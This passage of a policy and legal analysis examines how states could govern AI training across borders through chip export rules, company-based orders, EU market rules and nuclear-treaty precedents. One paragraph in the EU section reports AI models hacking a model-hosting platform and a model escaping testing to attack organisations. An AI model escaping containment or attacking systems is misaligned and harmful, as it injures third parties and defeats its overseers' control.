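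The rule also applies to chips that are already in place. If an operator starts renting more than the threshold to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips' location and owner stay the same. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that the duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

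Operators also have to consider their customers' customers. A Singaporean company with no Chinese owners may rent the chips, but if it trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one, BIS counts the computing power as provided "for" the Chinese company.

An operator also cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share resources and workloads through physical or digital connections "as a unified whole". If an operator rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, each site provides 4.75 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they provide 14.3 million. The 2023 American order on reporting large clusters had no such provision.

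A supplier is liable only if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability. Suppliers might therefore prefer not to ask who will use the chips, so BIS expects them to collect the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre operator in Malaysia may therefore lose its supply of chips because it doesn't know its final users or has promised not to name them.

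Data centres that served restricted companies before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and warns that filing an application by then is not enough. The provision covers a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the term, although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) finds that the rule does not specify what happens if BIS has not granted the licence in time.

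The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. Katten noticed that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, since it lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires a licence.

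The separate licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other listed countries applies whatever the customer does with the chips. For each application, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Most shipments to the UAE need a licence too, but BIS presumes approval, and listed buyers need none.

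### How much computing power the threshold allows

The H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so a restricted company crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100. These chips would draw about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with servers and cooling. For newer chips, the limit is 334 B200s or 223 B300s according to National Law Review, which is about four of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks.

If the 758 H100s reach 40% of their peak, as in the example run:

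- 758 × 3.42×10^21 FLOP per chip ≈ 2.59×10^24 FLOP in 100 days
- 10^25 ÷ 2.59×10^22 FLOP per day ≈ 386 days
- 5×10^26 ÷ 2.59×10^22 FLOP per day ≈ 19,300 days, or 53 years

A company that stayed just under the US threshold would thus need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and half a century to finish the example run. The US threshold is strict enough to rule out frontier training, and it also affects many smaller projects. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence.

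The European and Californian laws count the total computation behind a model, while the American rule counts the capacity that a customer can use. Capacity is much easier to measure, because the operator knows how many chips it is renting out when it signs the contract and doesn't need to find out what they compute. But because the count ignores time, a customer can keep 750 H100s for years without a licence, while one that needs 800 for a single week seems to require a licence.

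The rule is also unclear about whether an operator must combine the computing power rented by different customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site, the total is 15.8 million TPP.

The opposite case is a single company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would have 7,000 H100s and could in theory do 2.4×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If it used them all in one training run, the ten sites might become linked data centres, but each operator might not know about the other nine. Training over ordinary internet connections between ten providers would be slow and awkward, and this probably protects against such a run better than the rule does.

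### Chip, use and headquarters

The rule combines three anchors. American authority comes from the chip. The use that triggers the licence requirement is giving a customer access to more than 12 million TPP. Whether the requirement applies depends on where the customer is headquartered.

The table applies section 744.24 to a data centre in C that uses American-designed chips, with one case in Texas for comparison.

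| Customer | What it rents | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | 100,000 H100s in C | Yes |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | 100,000 H100s in C | Yes |
| French developer, training a model for a Chinese company | 100,000 H100s in C | Yes |
| French developer, training a model with no link to a restricted company | 100,000 H100s in C | No |
| Chinese developer | 700 H100s in C | No |
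| Chinese shopping site, only to rank products | 100,000 H100s in C | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |
| Chinese developer | 100,000 H100s in Texas | No |

According to National Law Review, the section covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips installed in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Texas without a licence under this section, though the US government could easily act against an American operator if it objected.

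The rule has little to do with the size or danger of training, as the example run shows. C's 100,000 chips alone are 132 times the threshold. If A is France, the developer can rent them without a licence under section 744.24, even if the model alarms every government involved. If A is China, the operator needs a licence. Renting 800 H100s to a Chinese hospital to read medical scans also requires one, because the rule does not distinguish training a model from running one.

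The rule's method is more useful for a treaty than its target. The rule attaches a lasting condition to the chip, and the operator needs permission when the use changes, so B no longer has to settle everything before export. Operators will have to keep a running total of the computing power that each group of customers can use. A treaty could keep the condition but replace "customer with headquarters in China" with "customer using more than 10^25 FLOP". Operators would then have to measure total computation as well as capacity.

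The rule gives B no new means of enforcement in C. B still relies on the threat to cut off future chips, which matters most to an operator that plans to expand.

### Whether BIS has this power

When BIS restricted Anthropic's models in June, it had to treat a user's access to a model as an export. For the November rule, BIS argues that the chip is the controlled item, and that renting it to a restricted company changes its end use, which already counts as an in-country transfer. BIS therefore does not have to claim that computing power is itself an export. The agency calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" because a Chinese company already needs a licence to have the chips shipped to it anywhere in the world. On this view, it makes little sense to forbid the company to buy the chips but let it use them remotely.

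The argument is strong as policy, but it doesn't settle what Congress has authorised. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its power over exports. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend that power to foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, wrote at the time that geography no longer limited the controls, but the bill has not become law and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS's support for the bill suggests that it lacked the power, though the agency could reply that it wanted Congress to confirm an existing power or grant a wider one.

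The doubt is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. It is weaker for new shipments, because a physical chip crosses a border and BIS regulations have long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Apart from the paperwork, a supplier that knows a Chinese developer will rent the chips has little basis for complaint.

The case is weaker for chips already in a data centre. When an operator in C accepts a new customer, no chip moves, and the operator is still renting out computing power, as it was before. BIS advised in 2009 that a remote customer receives nothing, so the operator could argue that replacing one remote customer with another transfers nothing either. BIS can reasonably answer that the chips now serve a company that could not lawfully have bought them. But that answer depends on treating a remote customer as a user of the chip, which the 2009 advice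 seemed to rule out.

The 90-day provision is the most doubtful part. It covers rentals that began before the rule existed, so there may have been no later change of use that BIS could call a transfer. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. This may be why the stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions" instead of a penalty. BIS can deny an operator more chips without first proving that the operator broke the law.

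BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 control always covered shipments made on a restricted company's behalf, including when that company was the buyer or remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. If INF Tech used most of the Jakarta data centre's capacity, the original shipment could be covered too, although it had seemed lawful.

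The wording gives BIS some support, since a data centre that buys chips to serve one Chinese customer is buying them "for" that customer in the ordinary sense. But companies had BIS's published advice from 2009 and 2014 to rely on, and the Commerce Department did not tell data centres to stop when it tightened its guidance earlier in 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past arrangements "contestable", which seems fair. A court would have good reason to hesitate before punishing a company for following the agency's published advice.

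John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule on the day of its release and did not object that BIS had acted without the bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

### Malaysia's response and the operators' contracts

Malaysia has the most to lose among Southeast Asian countries, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB, and it has chosen to comply. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that on 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to follow the American rules. He said the rules would give investors clear direction. He also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*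 (2026) reports that he would notify all 117 approved projects once the requirements were official.

A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and played down the effect, since Western companies dominate the largest data centres and mostly use them for their own needs. In CIMB's worst case, reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. This case assumes that data centres lose six months of operation and that companies postpone a quarter of the capacity now under construction.

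European governments resisted American export controls in the pipeline dispute of 1982. Malaysia could make much the same legal objection, because a Malaysian operator that rents chips in Johor to a Chinese customer may have no link with the United States except the chips. But Malaysia has no other supplier of comparable chips, and the United States has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's compliance is therefore weak evidence that it accepts the American legal claim.

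Cloud companies and data centre operators are likely to write the rule into their contracts. Katten advises them to screen customers' owners, forbid restricted uses and resale, and reserve the right to audit or cut off a customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing power for restricted companies separate from the rest. Suppliers that ship without a licence also have to tell the recipient in writing that any later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. The European Community objected to this use of private contracts in 1982, but the contracts now also cover what the operator's customers may do.

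The exemption for buyers with American parents gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five listed countries, because they can obtain chips there without a licence. They have no such advantage under section 744.24, which also applies to American operators abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that President Trump has recently spoken of restricting data centres that American companies run outside the United States, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

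The US government may learn the names of Chinese customers before the Malaysian government does, because operators need American licences by mid-February and Malaysia's disclosure law is still only a plan. An analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, quoted by The Straits Times, has urged the authorities to set up a confidential reporting system first.

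## Rules attached to the company or to the market

Once the chips are in C and D, B can influence their use mostly by threatening to withhold future deliveries. But B is also linked to the run through the operator of both sites, which is a B company, and A is linked to it through the developer, which is an A company. E has no company or chips in the run, but the developer wants to sell to people there. A rule attached to the company or to the market lets a state influence training abroad without entering the site or claiming authority over the hardware.

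### Orders to a company about its work abroad

A home state can order a company's managers, who live and work on its territory, to do something at a foreign site, and it can fine or prosecute them at home if they refuse. Its officials never cross a border, so the *Lotus* rule against enforcement abroad does not prevent this, though the host state may see little difference between such an order and foreign enforcement on its territory.

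The US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) is an example of a rule attached to the company. In 2013 American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for an email account whose contents Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court sided with the company, because nothing in the 1986 statute behind the warrant showed that Congress meant it to apply abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. A provider now has to hand over communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them.

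The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel an order for a customer's data only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. European Union data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities unless a treaty covers the request. A provider with customers in Germany can therefore face conflicting legal obligations. In June 2025 a director of Microsoft France told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the American authorities without France's consent.

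The CLOUD Act covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes those that rent out AI chips. Investigators need a criminal case to use it. If B were the United States and had made unlicensed training a crime, its prosecutors could already demand the operator's records from C and D. A regulator that wanted monthly reports would need a new statute. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it did after the CLOUD Act.

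*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments ask companies that supply computing power to secure their sites, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers claim, and cut off customers who break the rules. It argues that these companies already have enough billing and technical data to recognise large-scale training and measure its size without seeing a customer's code.

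This lets B see more of the example run than either host can, because the operator's head office has the logs from both sites and can add them up. If B learns on day 50 that the developer has no licence, it can order the operator to close the developer's account at both sites, which head office staff could do over the network. C might respond by ordering the operator to keep serving the developer.

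B loses its power if the developer moves to an operator from another country. Heim and colleagues accept this and argue that oversight through operators will work only if many states adopt it. Spare chips are scarce, so this problem is more serious for small training runs than for frontier ones.

A does not have this problem, because its authority over the developer applies whichever operator the developer uses. It can require a licence before the run starts and demand the developer's own count of the computation. Few states are home to a frontier developer, so a treaty that relied on home states would need few parties. But each of those states has a national champion to protect, and A has more reason than C or D to want the run to succeed.

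### How much computing American companies operate abroad

Richardson and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how far rules set by an operator's home state could reach. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers. They checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it turned up, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded investment of $360 billion. Because chip counts are public for few projects, they use investment as a rough measure of computing power.

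| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these are much larger than average. Chinese companies' projects outside China account for about 1% of the investment. American firms were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese firms in eight.

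The study's main weakness is that 53% of its projects have no identified operator. These projects hold 36% of the investment, so the American share of investment could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. Some operators are missing because the dataset includes planned projects that had not yet chosen one, and some of those projects may never be built. Chinese projects are probably undercounted because less information about them is public. The data also predate most of the current construction in the Gulf and Johor.

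The study's "operator" category is also broad. It includes Equinix, which mainly rents space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own machines. The United States can give Equinix orders, but a company like this may not know what its customers compute.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives the United States a possible legal claim over about 76% of global capacity, or 80% using the AI share. If the share on American soil is 72%, as Epoch AI estimates, and American companies operate 56% of the 18% outside both the United States and China, the total is about 82%. These figures are estimates of how much computing power American law could plausibly cover, and are a poor guide to how much of it Washington could control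 if a host government objected.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, 2025) uses the operator's nationality as one of three measures of a country's control over AI. The measures are how much AI computing power is on the country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The study applies them to nine leading cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found that a few regions and a handful of providers dominate, and that almost all the chips come from one maker. A country can therefore do well on location and badly on the other two measures, as C does in the example run, where B companies designed and operate its chips.

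Some governments want to depend less on American cloud companies. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying*. The act aims to keep foreign companies from operating the cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. American companies have responded with "sovereign" services, but Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* finds that these often change the form of a customer's dependence without ending it. If host countries replace American operators, Washington will be able to reach a smaller share of computing power through companies.

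### Subsidiaries and moved headquarters

An operator from B will often run its site in C through a local subsidiary. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice followed the traditional rule that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. Under that rule the subsidiary has C's nationality, and B has no direct authority over it. The Dutch judge in the *Sensor* case of 1982 reasoned similarly.

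B can avoid the difficulty by making the parent responsible. Since 2012 the United States has fined American parent companies when a foreign subsidiary they own or control does business with Iran that the parent could not lawfully do itself. B could similarly hold a parent liable if any company in its group served an unlicensed training run.

Orders for records work only if the parent can obtain them. In 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would control access to customers' data so that Microsoft could not hand it over. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018 and closed it in 2021. An operator could use the same arrangement to keep usage logs from B, but it would have to give up much of its control over its own business.

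The developer can also move its headquarters out of A. It can easily change its place of registration, but moving several thousand researchers is hard, and A keeps its authority over the people and assets that stay. Since 2004 the United States has taxed some relocated companies as if they were still American, including those whose former owners hold at least 80% of the new foreign parent. To deal with moves that change only the registration, a treaty could similarly treat the state where most of the developer's researchers work as its home state, or keep the old home state responsible for a few years after a move. Without such a clause, a developer could look for a lenient home state, much as shipowners register their ships in lenient states.

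### How the EU reaches developers through its market

E's claim is different because it depends on what the developer wants to sell. The EU has the most developed example of this kind of claim. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Under European Commission guidance, a model is placed on the market when it is first made available there by any route, including a download, a cloud service, or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send questions to a model on the developer's own servers. The act can therefore apply even if the model's weights never enter the EU.

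The EU's AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it sells a model there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers the Commission's AI Office, and must resign and report the reason if it thinks the developer is breaking the rules. This gives regulators someone in the EU to deal with, but the fines fall on the developer. Freshfields points out that the act's duties for importers and distributors cover AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. If a developer ignores the Commission, regulators therefore have no importer of the model to hold responsible.

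Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the EU does not license or forbid training runs. Developers must still document how they trained a model, publish a summary of the training data and, if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, assess and reduce the model's risks.

Copyright is the clearest case of a market rule that affects training abroad. Developers copy large amounts of text and images for training, and countries disagree about when this is lawful. Copyright law normally applies only where the copying happens. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) describes how a developer can exploit this by training in a permissive country and then selling the model in a strict one. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British developer, in London, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because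 it had too little evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

The EU closes part of the loophole by requiring every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have opted out of having their work copied. The European Commission's *Recital 106*, in the act's preamble, applies this duty wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU from lower standards elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital extends only the copyright policy duty in this way, not the duty to publish a data summary. A recital helps to interpret the law but is not binding by itself. If the developer in the example copied books in D, where this was legal, the EU could fine it for having no policy, but that would not make the copying an infringement of EU copyright.

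Rättzén worries that developers will face conflicting copyright laws for the same training run if other countries follow the EU, and suggests a treaty modelled on patents. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the owner of a patented manufacturing process can block imports of products made directly by that process abroad. States accepted this rule jointly, and it does not regulate the foreign factory. A treaty on training could likewise let states exclude models from unlicensed runs.

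### Territorial extension

The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls rules of this kind "territorial extensions" in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014). A connection with the state's territory triggers such a law, but the state then takes account of what happened abroad. Here, the connection is the sale of a model in the EU, and the EU takes account of the training in C and D. Scott reserves "extraterritorial" for laws that impose duties on people who have no relevant connection with the state's territory.

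The distinction helps because it places market rules on the least disputed ground of jurisdiction. A developer that objects to the conditions can decline to sell. But the link that makes the rules apply can be very weak. Article 2 also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, which could include a company in A if a customer forwards its report to Brussels. In such cases, territorial extension is hard to distinguish from ordinary extraterritorial law.

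The EU's attempt to charge airlines for their emissions shows that a lawful rule reaching beyond the EU's territory can still fail. From 2012, airlines were supposed to hold emission allowances for the whole of any flight to or from an EU airport, including the part over other countries and the high seas. The EU's Court of Justice upheld this in December 2011, partly because the aircraft was physically in the EU when the duty arose. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress authorised the government to do the same. In November 2012 the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights, and it has since applied the scheme mainly to flights within Europe. Foreign airlines could not easily abandon European airports, but their governments could threaten to retaliate against the EU. American objections to the AI Act are similar, since President Trump has accused the EU of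 using its technology laws to target American companies.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A regulation setting out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

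In the week of 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that the copyright questions went to developers that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the answers by October.

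If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test a model itself, impose a fine, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It may soon take formal action against two American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for more details in October. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

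Market access has been enough to make foreign developers answer questions, which is more than most states can achieve. No developer is known to have changed or stopped a training run because of the EU AI Act. The EU also depends heavily on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. A state that relies only on the market has no chips or logs within its territory to check the developer's figures against.

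### Certifying states instead of companies

The EU examines each provider and model, whereas *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes examining states. An International AI Organization would check whether each state's rules on civilian AI, and their enforcement, met an agreed standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could start the scheme and that the trade penalties would draw in others.

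The proposal borrows from three existing bodies:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises aviation safety, and other states decide what to do about a poor result. In 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico after its own review of Mexican supervision, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until 2023.
- The International Maritime Organization audits states against its shipping conventions.
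- The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of states with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then check transactions with those states more closely, which makes them slower and more expensive.

Certification leaves each state to supervise companies on its own territory, so no foreign inspector has to enter C. It also gives C's other exporters a reason to press their government for proper supervision. But it punishes a whole economy for the failings of one regulator, which may be fair if C is deliberately lenient, but not if a single operator deceives the regulator.

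The import ban is the plan's hardest practical problem. A customs officer inspecting a turbine cannot see which AI model helped design it. Importers would have to declare the AI used by every supplier, and as more companies use AI in design, accounting and customer service, almost every product would need a declaration. States could begin with a narrow list, such as models sold directly and products containing one, but goods designed with an uncertified model would then pass freely.

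Suppose that, in the example run, A and C are certified and D is not. The developer is from A, but 46,000 of the chips are in D, so a treaty would also have to define whether the finished model counts as AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. If the developer's home decides this, D can host any amount of training. If using any uncertified site disqualifies the model, 100 chips in D could make a model from A unsaleable. A threshold, perhaps 10% of the total computation, would be a reasonable compromise.

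Trade law would restrict the ban as well. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that the aim could justify a restriction, but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then accepted programmes that were comparable in effect to its own, and won a second case in 2001. An AI ban that certified only states would have the same flaw, unless it let a careful developer in an uncertified state prove its own compliance. That exception would require inspecting companies, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

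The scheme also needs the main AI powers to join. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and many of its exports will soon contain or depend on American AI. If it stayed out, the members would have to ban much of their trade with it, and few would do so. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could also move a training run outside the rules by taking it over. Certification looks more useful for bringing in smaller hosts once the main AI powers agree than for forcing those powers to agree.

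### Models that never reach the market

A developer might train a model and use it only within the company, for instance to speed up its own research. The preamble of the EU AI Act exempts a company's model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the condition that the model does not pose systemic risk. This follows a sentence in the preamble, in the version published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

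Taken literally, that sentence would cover the example run even if nobody outside the developer ever used the model. But the act's articles apply to models placed on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes research and testing before that point. If the model stays in A, nothing in the EU triggers the act, and a recital is a weak basis for applying it anyway. The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may show how far the Commission will go. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the act's research exemption. Both companies already sell other models in the EU, which gives the Commission an argument it would not have against a developer with no European customers.

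Rules attached to the market work poorly for a model that its developer uses only internally. Such a model is more usefully regulated through the developer's home state, the operator's home state and the host states. This weakness matters more as developers use their best models on their own research before selling them.

The AI Act also treats publishing a model's weights for anyone to download as placing the model on the market, even if it is free. Arab48 explains that openly licensed models escape some documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a data summary, and that models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Commission can fine the developer and order it to remove the files, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have saved. A rule that takes effect on release therefore comes too late to withdraw an open model, so E would have to see the test results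 before the developer published the weights.

A developer can try to keep its open model out of the EU through the licence. In 2025 Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models withheld rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the model's provider. That company may be small and not know what data the developer used, so it cannot realistically meet a provider's duties. The rule discourages European businesses from using the model but puts no pressure on the developer.

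Finally, a developer can leave the market or refuse to recognise the regulator. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has ignored tens of millions of euros in fines from European data protection authorities. Fines have little effect on a company with no assets, staff or important customers in the place that imposes them.

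Regulators then have to turn to the companies that connect a developer with its users. On 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual nude images took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they kept such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). E could similarly order app stores and cloud companies to stop offering the model from the example run. Determined users would still reach it through a foreign network connection, but the developer would lose most of its business customers in E.

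How much E can demand depends on how much those customers are worth to the developer. Suppose the developer earns €40 billion a year worldwide, €8 billion of it in E. If E requires documents and safety tests that cost €50 million, the developer will comply. If E requires it to cancel the run, and having a weaker model would reduce its worldwide sales by a quarter, complying would cost it €10 billion and leaving E would cost it €8 billion, so it will leave. If a second state with an equally large market made the same demand, leaving both would cost €16 billion, and the developer would do better to cancel the run.

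## How nuclear and chemical weapons treaties combined place, activity and material

Every anchor leaves a gap in the example run. The states that negotiated controls on nuclear and chemical weapons had similar difficulties, and over about forty years they added further anchors, usually after a state had exploited a gap.

### Safeguards on particular items

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. In these checks, known as safeguards, inspectors mainly compare a state's records of its uranium and plutonium with their own measurements at its plants.

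At first, IAEA safeguards covered only particular items. Under *The Agency's Safeguards System* (INFCIRC/66, 1968), the agency could apply safeguards if it had helped supply a project, if the parties to a sale asked it to check the goods, or if a state volunteered some of its own plants. If a state received a reactor under such an agreement, the safeguards also covered the plutonium the reactor produced and anything the state later produced with that plutonium.

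If B had sold C its 100,000 chips on similar terms, inspectors could have tracked the weights trained on them, and perhaps a later model trained on the first model's answers. American rules on foreign-made chips also extend from one item to products made with it, but the IAEA's authority came from an agreement that the recipient government had signed.

A state could still build a second plant with its own materials, and the IAEA had no right to inspect it. Israel built its reactor at Dimona with French help and without IAEA safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan still accept inspections only at the facilities they declare, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website.

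### Safeguards on everything in the state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed that gap for most of the world. Under Article III, each party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), applies these safeguards to a state's peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". They now apply regardless of who supplied the material. A later IAEA paper describes this as a move from facility-specific arrangements to a system for the full fuel cycle.

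The model agreement works like an audit, meant to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg for plutonium. The state keeps accounts of its material, divided into areas, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. For each area, the inspectors report how much material is unaccounted for, with a margin of error. The IAEA exempts small amounts, such as a kilogram of plutonium, if the state asks.

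An AI treaty that copied this model would have two obvious gaps. The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards, and they admit inspectors only at sites they offer. A rule that exempted the United States and China in the same way would miss about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, and need not reveal classified details of that use. Under a similar clause, C's government could declare the data centre military halfway through the run.

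### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and had reported no diversion before 1991. After the Gulf War the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspections at any location the inspectors named. The inspectors found that Iraq had been working secretly for years on several ways of enriching uranium. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no reason to enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

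Safeguards failed in Iraq because the IAEA checked only what the state had declared, although INFCIRC/153 covered all of its nuclear material, declared or not. North Korea then showed that the agency's existing power to ask for more was weak. In 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT. An IAEA booklet cites both cases to explain why the agency had to start looking for undeclared material and activities, and why it needed new legal authority for some of the measures.

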